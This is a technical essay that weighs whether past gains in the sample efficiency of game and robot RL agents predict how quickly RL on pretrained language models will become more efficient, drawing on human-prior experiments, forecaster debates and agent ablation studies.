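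However, a small change can still take many samples to find. In the GSM8K experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 rollouts, and the resulting update fits into 208 bits. Even if some of those rollouts were unnecessary, the gap leaves plenty of room for an algorithm that finds the same change with fewer samples. Pretraining may have already supplied the gain from learning representations and still left other ways to make RL more efficient.

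### People without their visual cues

If people learn quickly because of prior knowledge, they should learn more slowly when they can't use it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They redrew the game in several ways that left its structure and shortest solution unchanged. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them the controls but not the goal.

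Similar changes were also tested on an RL agent that earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. The agent played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it.

| Version of the game | Average time for people | Effect on the RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | – |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | No significant change |
| Misleading pictures, such as ladders drawn as fire | 6.1 minutes | Not tested |
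| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | No significant change |
| Textured background that hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | No significant change |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | Nearly twice as many steps |
| All object cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | Not tested |

In the last version of the game, people died 40 times on average instead of about three, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The agent started with no prior that keys open doors, so it did no worse when the key became a plain block. It did take longer when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its vision network applies the same filters everywhere on the screen, so what it learns about one platform carries over to any other that looks the same. Even an agent with random weights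 therefore has some priors, which here come from its designers.

Dubey and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect in this comparison, because they averaged five runs of the agent per version and counted only runs that finished the game. The experiment also gave a reward only at the end, and an ordinary RL agent did not come close to reaching it in 10 million steps. The agent's main difficulty was therefore finding the goal, which better vision alone would not have solved.

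People's difficulties were partly of the same kind. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. These players could see the blocks but didn't know what they were for. Language pretraining can teach a model that a key opens a door, which the self-supervised methods behind the later game agents could not have done. Language pretraining may therefore supply a kind of knowledge that played no part in the recorded gains in games.

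Hiding the cues made people about 11 times slower, but that did not bring them down to the agent's level. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, more than 1,300 times as many. The 11-fold and 1,300-fold figures come from different games, and players in the hardest version still knew about gravity and what the arrow keys do. But the experiment leaves a large part of the gap unexplained, and a better learning algorithm in the brain could account for some of it.

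Strong priors can also do harm. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A pretrained model has the same weakness if it never tries a strategy that pretraining made unlikely, because RL can only reinforce what the model does.

### How much of the human advantage is prior knowledge

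Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong, uses the experiment in a wider argument. Knoche argues that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already had nearly two decades of pretraining, whereas a network that starts from random weights has to learn in the same run what the teenager learned as a toddler. The common comparison between the teenager and self-driving systems, which need enormous amounts of data, is therefore weak evidence about the learning algorithm. The same kind of network can learn quickly from a strong base even if it looks hopeless from scratch. A modern language model, for example, can often pick up a new notation from one example.

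Knoche attributes the gap partly to priors and partly to the brain's size and its apparent ability to plan with an internal model of the world. Priors account for many of the most extreme comparisons, and they help to explain which games agents trained from scratch still play badly. EfficientZero V2 has a median score of 129% on Atari 100k, but in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore sensibly, it scores 100 points against about 70,000 for a person.

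Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the essay disputes, agrees in the comments that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving practice with a company's whole data set is unfair. He says a fair test would give an existing learning algorithm 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a car. Byrnes thinks no current algorithm would learn to drive that way, and that a company would already have done it if one could.

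Byrnes also doubts that the amount of human experience explains much. Knoche estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a frontier model. Yet people born blind miss nearly all of it and are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight itself matters. This is a strong argument against measuring a prior by the amount of data behind it, though a smaller amount of the right experience may be enough.

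Knoche conceded in reply that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning models of the world that transfer to new situations. But Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

If Byrnes is right, much better learning algorithms are possible even for a system with a rich prior, so progress in RL on language models need not slow just because the models are already pretrained. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, is unsure whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years or has just used broader and better data. Knoche expects further gains but thinks most will use more computation per example. If so, they will reduce the total cost of training by less than the drop in samples suggests.

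### The premise most open to attack

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that the gains in games came mainly from faster representation learning. Retuning Rainbow involved no new way of learning representations, and EfficientZero relied on search and corrected value estimates as well as its consistency loss. Knoche, who otherwise agrees with much of the argument, attributes the efficiency of EfficientZero's successor to planning with a learned model of the game.

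The essay gives similar credit to Dreamer, a series of agents that practise inside a learned simulation. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. Learning such a simulation involves learning representations, but the agent then practises inside it, and next-token pretraining does not provide that practice.

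A forecast depends heavily on how much of the gain in games came from faster representation learning. Suppose that each technique multiplied efficiency independently. If faster representation learning accounts for six of the roughly nine doublings between DQN and EfficientZero, the other three amount to one doubling every 27 months, and the game record would be far too optimistic a guide to language-model RL. If it accounts for only three, the remaining six amount to one every 13 or 14 months, which is still within Dorner's range for Atari.

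## The case that the game record is still a guide

Even if pretraining has used up one source of efficiency gains, forecasters can still learn something from the game record. How much they can learn depends on whether they make a strong claim or a weak one.

The strong claim is that sample efficiency in language-model RL will double as quickly as it did on Atari. It doubled there every 10 to 18 months, so three years at that pace would cut the rollouts needed for a given result by a factor of 4 to 12. The weak claim is that RL on language models will probably improve at a rate of some similar order, whichever methods turn out to work. This is much easier to defend, but if "similar" covers everything from 1.3-fold to fourfold a year, three years could bring anything from a doubling to a 64-fold gain, which makes the claim much less useful for planning around a date.

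Hardly anyone defends the strong claim outright. Dorner, who measured the doubling times, warns that they could mislead because agents may approach a limit on how few samples they can learn from, and because gains from retuning diminish and often don't carry over to new tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* comes closest to the strong claim, because it uses Dorner's growth rate as evidence about AI research in general. However, it estimates how productive research is and does not project the doubling time forward.

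Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, holds something like the weak claim, as does Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus. Hoogland infers a pattern from games but not a rate of progress.

### Research effort and the bottleneck of the day

Progress on Atari came from several ideas. Dorner found only marginal gains in the year and a half before the 2017 agent C51. C51 learned a distribution of possible future rewards instead of a single average, and other researchers quickly refined the idea and combined it with older ones. By mid-2018 it no longer played a large part in new records. Later gains came from retuning, training on shifted images, self-supervised prediction and planning with a learned model.

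An optimist concludes that the particular tricks matter little. Learning to represent the screen was a bottleneck around 2020, so researchers worked on it. RL on language models has other bottlenecks, and far more money is going into removing them.

Other fields have improved at similar rates. Dorner cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months over six years. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang says that KataGo, an open-source project, had cut the compute for training a strong Go program from scratch 40-fold by 2020, which is just over five halvings. A Go program receives the position of every stone directly, so it doesn't have to learn to read a screen, though it still has to learn which features of a position matter.

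Epoch AI puts the link between effort and progress into a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects must balance, which gives

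growth rate of A = r × growth rate of E, where r = λ / β

When r = 1, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency. Epoch AI's median estimate of r for reinforcement learning, based on Dorner's trend, is above 1. But that estimate uses a single data point for progress and a count of authors for effort, and values below 1 also fit. For the chess engine Stockfish, which has much better data, the estimate is 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

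The forecast can hold even if r is low, provided effort grows fast enough. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate that from 2022 to 2025 OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If the effort that goes into RL efficiency tripled every year, efficiency would double about every two years even with an r of 0.32, an estimate economists have made for the US economy as a whole. That is slower than the Atari rate but of the same order. Ho and Whitfill would not put much weight on such a calculation. They point out that counts of papers or staff miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and that economists built the model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year.

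Greenblatt reasons from the labs' incentives. Asked in 2025 for the best evidence that RL methods were becoming more sample-efficient, Greenblatt conceded that there wasn't great evidence of recent improvement in the algorithms. Many papers reported large gains, but it was hard to be confident in them, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's large improvement over 3.5 Sonnet came from better RL algorithms. Greenblatt still inferred that the labs had made substantial progress privately, because scaling up RL was working so well that they had strong reasons to make it efficient. Greenblatt also expected RL to benefit from smarter base models and from better architectures and optimisers developed for pretraining.

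Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), also by Greenblatt, is more cautious about that last source. Greenblatt expects most pretraining improvements to carry over to RL but calls this very unclear, because the two kinds of training differ so much. The paper also offers a better argument that trends outlast techniques. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That trend stayed surprisingly smooth while the labs shifted from larger pretraining runs to RL and longer reasoning. However, it measures capability rather than sample efficiency, and the labs were also using more compute.

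The argument from incentives has a weak point, which is that a lab can improve its models by buying more data instead of using fewer samples. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, thinks the labs have mostly done that. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, his June 2026 essay, argues that a lab can train very inefficiently and still make a profit, because it spreads the cost of teaching a skill over billions of sessions. Patel also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy training tricks that way, so he infers that data drives most of the progress.

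This inference is weaker than it looks, since labs also publish methods (DeepSeek published GRPO) and can rediscover each other's secrets. But it still undercuts the argument that strong incentives lead to large gains in sample efficiency. Similarly, the large gain from retuning Rainbow came only when researchers made saving samples a goal. Labs have a better reason to save rollouts than game researchers had to save frames, especially on tasks that take hours. Even so, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that expects rapid software progress, says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language-model training has become.

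### How much practice a pretrained model still needs

If pretraining had already supplied most of the possible gain, pretrained models should learn new skills from little practice. Patel argues that they don't. In GRPO, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task that a student would practise once or twice. Each new skill also takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. For instance, companies that supply this material advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

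Patel sets these needs beside those of people:

| What is learned | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Language, up to adulthood | About 200 million tokens heard and read | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| One practice problem | One or two attempts | Hundreds to thousands of rollouts |
| Driving | About 20 hours, after 16 years of other experience | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the 16 years |

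Patel puts the gap in language data at close to a million-fold, though at 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. The GSM8K experiment with 13 trainable parameters also used only 12 rollouts per problem, far fewer than Patel's figure for rollouts.

A common objection is that evolution gave people a kind of pretraining too. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained network. More likely, it found good settings and objectives for learning within a lifetime. Patel's more relevant answer for RL is that even if trillions of tokens of pretraining only give a model what evolution gave people, that doesn't explain why the model still needs so much data to learn the next skill. An educated person, for example, can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

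Others expect larger models to close the gap, because larger models learn more from each token. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to many pretraining runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E here is the loss that no model can remove. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between weights and data, the term for weights equals β/α times the term for data. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that ratio is about 0.82. An infinitely large model would eliminate the term for weights, so the term for data could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The model would then need about 8.5 times fewer tokens, since 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more.

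Readers of Dwarkesh Patel's site object that loss is the wrong measure. People are far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so equal loss doesn't mean equal understanding. One reader adds that a modest fall in pretraining loss could make a model much more efficient at learning through RL or from examples in its prompt. The scaling law doesn't predict either kind of efficiency. Learning from the prompt can be very efficient, although the model loses what it learned once the examples are removed.

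The comparison with a student is also flawed because a student who fails a problem usually reads the worked solution or gets an explanation, while a model trained with basic GRPO learns only whether it passed. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that RL on long tasks provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Part of the gap between the student and the model therefore comes from the feedback, and developers would have to make the feedback more informative to close that part.

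Still, there is probably a lot of room left for improvement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that the training efficiency of a future AI system able to do AI research could improve about 10,000-fold before it matched human learning. That is about 13 doublings, which would take 11 to 20 years at the Atari rate. The estimate concerns compute for the whole of training, so it isn't a forecast for RL rollouts, but it does suggest that progress won't stop soon for lack of room.

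But a forecaster can't predict how fast models will improve just from knowing that they have room to. The human brain shows that learning from less data is possible, and this was just as true during the decades when AI researchers made little headway. Patel's evidence can even count against the optimists, since models still need this much practice after several years in which labs had strong reasons to reduce it.

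### Go programs that did without human games

In Go, researchers removed a useful prior and got a stronger player. According to DeepMind (2017), the early versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. The networks learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through RL by playing against themselves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

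*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, given only the rules. A tree search uses a neural network to examine possible continuations and picks a better move than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the moves that the search picked and the winner of the game, which makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi.

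In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland argued in early 2025 that this pattern recurs, with researchers first using imitation of people to get RL working and later finding out how to do without it. Hoogland's other examples are DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without the human recordings earlier agents used, and AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems by generating its own proofs. Language models have so far completed only the first step. Hoogland thinks AI safety researchers have moved too far from treating AlphaZero as a reference class and will regret it. If Hoogland is right, the pretrained prior is temporary, and the record of learning from scratch may become more relevant as RL replaces imitation.

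DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL without first imitating worked solutions, may be a first sign of this. ARC Prize's *R1-Zero R1 Results Analysis* says that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck" and is more important than R1, which did use such solutions. But R1-Zero still started from a base model pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, so skipping a small amount of imitation left nearly all of the prior in place.

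Go was also unusually well suited to learning without human games. A program can simulate the game perfectly, the rules determine the winner, and the agent can play as many games as the hardware allows. One respondent to Hoogland makes this point and expects slower progress in fields without such an exact reward or so much data. Self-play also helps because even two random players produce a winner, and an agent playing an equal wins about half the time, which is when a win-or-lose reward carries the most information.

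Hoogland's other examples are less clear-cut. Commenters pointed out that DreamerV3 received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, played with simplified controls for breaking blocks, and found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its successor, Dreamer 4, returned to training on human recordings. AlphaProof trained on problems that people had written. The analogy works best for formal mathematics and some kinds of programming, where a computer can check each attempt, but people or other models still have to supply worthwhile problems.

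AlphaGo Zero is also poor evidence about sample efficiency. It showed that an agent can surpass the human examples it might have learned from, but it needed a vast number of games, which were quick to simulate. Byrnes, in the comments on Knoche's essay, puts AlphaZero's training at 40 million games. A lab whose rollouts each take an hour of computer use couldn't run enough of them to replace its prior this way. KataGo's 40-fold reduction bears more directly on the forecast, because it measures how fast people improved a method that already worked.

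### Game agents that started with a prior

The contrast between game agents that start from nothing and language models that start from a rich prior also doesn't fit some of the best-known game agents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, began by imitating recorded games between skilled people. By Knoche's figures, the recordings amounted to about 18 years of play, and AlphaStar then needed another 13,300 years of play against itself to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. About 99.9% of its experience therefore came from RL. An agent with a good start can still have a great deal to learn, though StarCraft recordings are a much narrower prior than the text used to train a language model.

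*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) argues that RL researchers usually train agents from scratch, but that large projects rarely do. OpenAI spent ten months training its Dota 2 agent and kept changing the network and the game interface. Restarting each time would have cost too much, so the team transferred the trained weights into each new version. The OpenAI team that taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube also rarely started from scratch, and instead trained new networks to imitate earlier ones.

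Agarwal and colleagues tested how much such reuse saves on ten Atari games. They took a DQN agent that had trained for 200 million frames and had nearly stopped improving. With a lower learning rate, it scored 50% higher after 1 million more frames. When they also replaced the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, the agent needed 20 million more frames to match one trained from scratch with the new optimiser for 400 million.

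In a harder test, Agarwal and colleagues gave a new agent access to a teacher trained for 400 million frames and to some of the teacher's recorded play. The student got 10 million frames of training, and without help it reached about 39% of the teacher's score. None of the five existing methods they tried produced a student that surpassed the teacher, and some students got worse as the researchers withdrew the teacher's help. Their own method, QDagger, produced a student that did surpass the teacher. QDagger first trains the student on the recorded play, then combines learning from reward with imitation of the teacher, reducing the imitation to nothing by 6 million frames.

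The experiment supports the weak claim in a way that the Atari trend can't. All these students had the same prior available, and the algorithm determined how much they gained from it. Better algorithms can therefore still save samples after an agent has a good starting point. (The 10 million frames leave out the teacher's 400 million, just as a count of RL rollouts leaves out pretraining.)

This evidence doesn't support the strong claim. A teacher that already plays the same game is a far more specific prior than general text, and QDagger is a single improvement, which can't establish a rate of progress. AlphaStar and the Dota agent also aren't part of the record used to estimate the doubling times. A trend in how quickly researchers improved agents with a prior would be a closer match for language models, but in 2022 Agarwal and colleagues found that few researchers had studied such agents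 as a problem in their own right.

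## How much of the progress in games came from better representations

The argument against using progress in games to predict progress in language-model RL depends on the claim that game agents came to need fewer samples mainly because researchers found faster ways to learn representations. That claim is wrong for Atari up to 2018, plausible for simulated robots that learn from images, and only partly right for the agents that learned Atari games from two hours of play.

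### Atari up to 2018

Dorner's doubling times for Atari come from the training curves of 13 agents: DQN, nine of its direct descendants, and three agents of other designs (A3C, Reactor and LASER). None of them trained on a self-supervised loss or on altered images. UNREAL, a DeepMind agent from the same period that used auxiliary losses, is missing because its evaluation protocol differed. Five agents designed for small amounts of data, including DrQ and an early version of SPR, appear only in a separate comparison and don't affect the doubling times. On the full set of 57 games, the sample-efficiency record set in 2018 still stood when the data ended in August 2020.

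Most of the 13 agents changed how DQN estimates value. Double DQN, for example, corrects a bias in DQN's training target, which contains the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose four moves are all really worth 5 points, and the network puts them at 4, 5, 5 and 6. DQN trains on the 6, and the error then spreads to earlier states. Double DQN chooses the move with the current weights θ but evaluates it with an older copy of the network, θ⁻:

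target = r + γ · Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

The older copy is less likely to overrate the same move, so the target usually ends up closer to 5. The dueling network, from 2016, splits the estimate into the value V of the situation and the advantage A of each move:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − max A(s, a′))

Experience with any one move then improves V(s), the value estimate that all the moves share. Other agents explore better by adding noise to the network's weights. Rainbow combines six such changes, including the one from C51.

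These methods would help even an agent that could read the screen perfectly, since the overestimation in the example has nothing to do with vision. Bigger networks don't explain the trend, because the DQN variants that dominate the trend all had networks of the same size. Some of the gain may have come from better features. C51 predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of a single number, and this richer target may train the vision layers better, much as an auxiliary loss does. But this would be a side effect of better value learning, and it probably accounts for a small part of the trend.

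### Control from images and from simulator state

Simulated robots offer a rough natural experiment because some agents learn to control them from images, while others receive the robot's state directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an image as a function of the body's true state and irrelevant context, such as the colour of the floor. An agent that learns from images has to recover the state while it learns to move. An agent given the state has little perception to learn, so its progress should come mostly from other sources.

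Efficiency still doubled every 11 months on average when agents learned from the state. From images it doubled about every 5 months. Two of the bodies appear in similar form in both sets of tasks, which allows a closer comparison:

| Body | Doubling times from state | Doubling times from images |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 14.6 and 10.9 months | 4.5, 3.9 and 3.8 months |
| Running "cheetah" | 8.8 and 7.3 months | 3.7, 8.5 and 9.2 months |
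| Average over all tasks and scores | 11 months | 5 months |

Each figure within a cell is for a different target score.

Sample efficiency doubles every 11 months for state-based agents (1.1 doublings a year) and every 5 months for image-based agents (2.4 a year). If image-based agents improve at control as fast as state-based ones, and the rest of their progress comes from better perception, then perception would account for 1.3 doublings a year, or about 55% of their progress. This share depends heavily on the task, even within one pair of benchmarks. The same calculation gives about 68% for the walker but only 11% for the cheetah.

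Several differences between the benchmarks make the 55% figure unreliable:

- The state-based results go back three years further, to 2015. Control methods may have improved faster in the later years, and this calculation would credit the difference to perception.
- The first image-based results were weak, so they were easy to beat.
- Many researchers working from images explicitly aimed for sample efficiency.
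- The two benchmarks score performance differently, so the target scores don't represent equal levels of skill.

State-based tasks can also involve representation learning. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, OFENet and TD7, that learn features by prediction even when their input is a short list of numbers. They show that a useful representation involves more than recognising what is in an image. However, neither is among the agents behind Dorner's trend, where the main advances were second value networks, better exploration and learned models of how the body moves.

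Progress in perception should slow down once image-based agents learn as quickly as state-based ones. That had not happened by 2026 on the bodies that are hardest to control. Liu and colleagues trained an agent both to predict its own future features and to reconstruct the next image, and tested it on 28 tasks with 500,000 steps each. It scored higher on average than earlier agents that used only one kind of prediction, with the largest gains on simulated dogs and humanoids. Adding the two losses didn't reliably help, so they placed small extra layers between the shared features and the feature-prediction loss. Representation learning therefore remains an important source of progress in control from images, as it was in 2020.

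### What retuning achieved on Atari 100k

The Atari 100k benchmark was first used to showcase SimPLe, an agent that trained inside a learned video model. Its developers found that it learned far more than Rainbow from the same data. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) pointed out in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that SimPLe used little real experience (102,400 steps) but many samples from its learned model.

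Their retuned agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow, instead replays its real experience more often. It makes one update per step of play, while the original made one every four steps. Schwarzer and colleagues ran it 100 times on each game and report a median of 18.9% of human level, above the published medians of SimPLe (14.4%) and CURL (17.5%). They say that it and DrQ(ε), a retuned DrQ, beat existing methods by changing only hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. DrQ(ε) still trains on shifted images, but its median of 31.3% is well above the 26.8% first published for DrQ.

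The tenfold gain from retuning Rainbow is over three doublings. A forecaster can't subtract these from the nine doublings between DQN and EfficientZero, because the tenfold gain applies to much lower scores. Still, retuning accounts for a large part of the early progress on this benchmark.

DrQ's own contribution is less certain than its published score suggests. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, notes that DrQ was built on the dueling network but had never been compared with it. With DrQ's hyperparameters and no altered images, the dueling network reached a median score of 23.0%. Korkmaz calculates that DrQ's advantage over this baseline is 11%, compared with the 82% advantage its developers had reported over Data-Efficient Rainbow. The dueling network scored 15% higher than a later re-implementation of DrQ, but it would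 score well below DrQ(ε). Shifting images therefore seems to help on Atari only in some set-ups.

Korkmaz also ran C51, which had set records with 200 million frames, and it reached a median of only 9.4% on Atari 100k. One proposed reason is that learning a whole distribution takes more data than learning an average. The dueling network led on the median, but its mean score of 29% was slightly below C51's 31% and double DQN's 32%. The results still make it risky to treat progress before and after 2018 as a single trend, because a method that needs fewer samples to reach a high score may save few or none in the first two hours of play.

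### Self-supervised losses against shifted images

Li and colleagues tested whether self-supervised losses help an agent that already trains on augmented (altered) images. They added various losses to SAC, trained it on randomly cropped images, and tested it on six robot tasks, with 100,000 steps and ten runs each. Of the 19 versions with self-supervised losses, 11 failed to improve on SAC with cropping alone, and some did worse than SAC with unaltered images. No version with a single loss, or with two losses combined by hand, beat DrQ or a similar agent, RAD, both of which use augmentation without a self-supervised loss.

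A search program then looked for the best mixture of losses and weights. When it searched on all six tasks at once, it found a mixture that did slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, the agent learned nothing useful without augmentation, and random cropping alone beat the self-supervised methods.

For the robot tasks, these results support the view that representations matter, because augmentation teaches a network which differences between images to ignore. The results are sometimes taken as evidence against that view. Researchers choosing a technique need to know whether the gain comes from cropping or from an extra loss, but a forecaster can group the two when estimating whether a pretrained model already has the gain.

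That group had worse results overall on Atari. On seven games, with 20 runs each, adding augmentation to Data-Efficient Rainbow lowered its overall score, and most of the self-supervised losses didn't help. Only one, which trained the network to reconstruct the image, clearly improved on the plain agent. Seven games is a small sample, and Li and colleagues warn that scores varied widely between runs. They also used CURL's form of augmentation, which may not suit DrQ. But if representation learning had been the main obstacle on Atari, more of these methods should have visibly raised scores.

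### BBF's ablations

The strongest evidence for self-supervision on Atari comes from BBF, the 2023 agent that passed human level without planning ahead. BBF builds on SR-SPR, which already used SPR's loss for predicting future features. When an agent makes many updates on little data, its network overfits the early experience. To counter this, SR-SPR periodically resets part of the network to random values and retrains it on the stored experience. These resets allow a replay ratio, the number of updates per step, as high as 16.

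Schwarzer and colleagues then enlarged the network and changed several training settings. The resulting agent, BBF, needed a fifth as many samples as SR-SPR to reach human level, and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN, Rainbow and IQN. In an ablation experiment, they removed or replaced BBF's components one at a time. The scores below are interquartile means, where 1 is human level.

| Component | What BBF does | Result of the comparison |
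|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | Trains on SPR's loss | 0.940 with it and 0.826 without it, at 2 updates per step |
| Replay ratio | Makes 8 updates per step | 1.045 at 8 updates per step, against 0.940 at 2 |
| Resets | Every 40,000 updates, resets the later layers fully and moves the image layers 50% of the way to random values | Removing resets does clear harm; moving the image layers 50% works better than SR-SPR's 20% |
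| Network size | Uses 15 layers, each four times the usual width | Narrower versions do increasingly badly |
| Update horizon | Shortens from 10 steps to 3 after each reset | Much better than a fixed 3 or 10 |
| Weight decay | Steadily shrinks the weights, at a rate of 0.1 | A significant gain, larger at higher replay ratios |

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), a paper on keeping networks able to learn, reports the self-prediction figures from the original BBF results.

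The update horizon is the number of real rewards in the training target:

target = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ · max Q(s_{t+n}, a′)

With n at 10, a reward quickly affects the estimates for earlier states, but the target also includes the results of older, worse play. Lowering n to 3 slows learning but makes the final estimates more accurate. BBF starts with n at 10 after each reset, when the network has to relearn quickly, and then lowers it to 3. Over the same period, it raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997 so that distant rewards count for more, which also worked better than keeping γ fixed.

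Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as the most important of BBF's changes, followed by the replay ratio, the resets, the shrinking horizon and weight decay. Self-prediction is sixth, but removing it still lowers BBF's score by 12%. Schwarzer and colleagues say that this seems to contradict Li and colleagues.

The two findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues used much smaller networks and tested predictions within a single transition, while SPR predicts several steps ahead. A larger network that updates more often has more opportunity to overfit, so an extra training target may help it more.

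Schwarzer and colleagues find it striking that BBF and EfficientZero, the two agents that reached human level, share nearly the same self-prediction loss. But EfficientZero also reuses its stored experience about as heavily as BBF. It makes only 1.2 updates per step, but each uses eight times as much data as one of BBF's. Comparing the two agents therefore can't separate the effect of self-prediction from that of heavy reuse.

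Self-prediction may help BBF in ways other than improving its representation. SPR's loss compares the network with a slow-moving copy of itself, so it also discourages the network from changing too quickly. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* tests this effect by removing the loss and periodically resetting the main network to its slow-moving copy. The resets raised the score from 0.826 to 0.891, recovering 57% of what BBF lost without the loss, even though they don't train the agent to predict the game. Perhaps half of the apparent benefit of self-prediction comes from stability.

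BBF's fivefold gain over SR-SPR supports the same conclusion, since both agents use SPR's loss. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings and a sixteenfold gain is four, so if the gain over the older agents were exactly sixteenfold, more than half of its doublings would have come after self-prediction was in place. The larger vision network may also learn better features, so this part of the gain isn't entirely separate from representation. The gain over DQN alone was much bigger, at about nine doublings, the same as EfficientZero's. The step from SR-SPR to BBF makes up a quarter of it.

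Researchers could have tuned BBF too closely to the benchmark's 26 games, so Schwarzer and colleagues repeated the ablations on 29 other Atari games. Scores there were lower, but BBF's components generally helped even more.

### Ensembles and longer runs

A 2026 result shows that averaging can help BBF about as much as self-prediction does. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and used the average of their value estimates both to choose moves and to compute training targets. If each estimate has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of K estimates has variance

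σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

The variance falls to 20% of the original with five independent networks, but only to 60% if the networks have a correlation of 0.5. Each network therefore had its own store of experience and its own self-prediction loss, to keep the networks as independent as possible.

At two updates per step, the ensemble scored 0.96 and a single BBF network scored 0.84. A single network widened to about the ensemble's total size scored 0.72. Extra capacity alone therefore lowered the score, so the ensemble's gain must come from the averaging. The ensemble took about eight times as much computing time as BBF.

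The single network scored 0.84, but the same agent scored 0.940 at the same replay ratio in the original BBF results. The difference of 0.10 is nearly as large as the effect of removing self-prediction. Comparisons within one team's experiments are more reliable than comparisons between teams, but an effect of this size still takes many runs to measure well.

Stronger baselines have also reduced SPR's apparent lead over Rainbow. In the runs reported with BBF, Data-Efficient Rainbow had a mean score of 35% and SPR had 62%. *NASDAQ* (2026) includes an enhanced Rainbow that scores 54%, against 65% for SPR. Newer agents that learn features through prediction score higher. MR.Q reaches 91%, and the agent introduced in *NASDAQ*, which has the same name, reaches 93%. DreamerV3, which also trains inside its learned model, reaches 125%.

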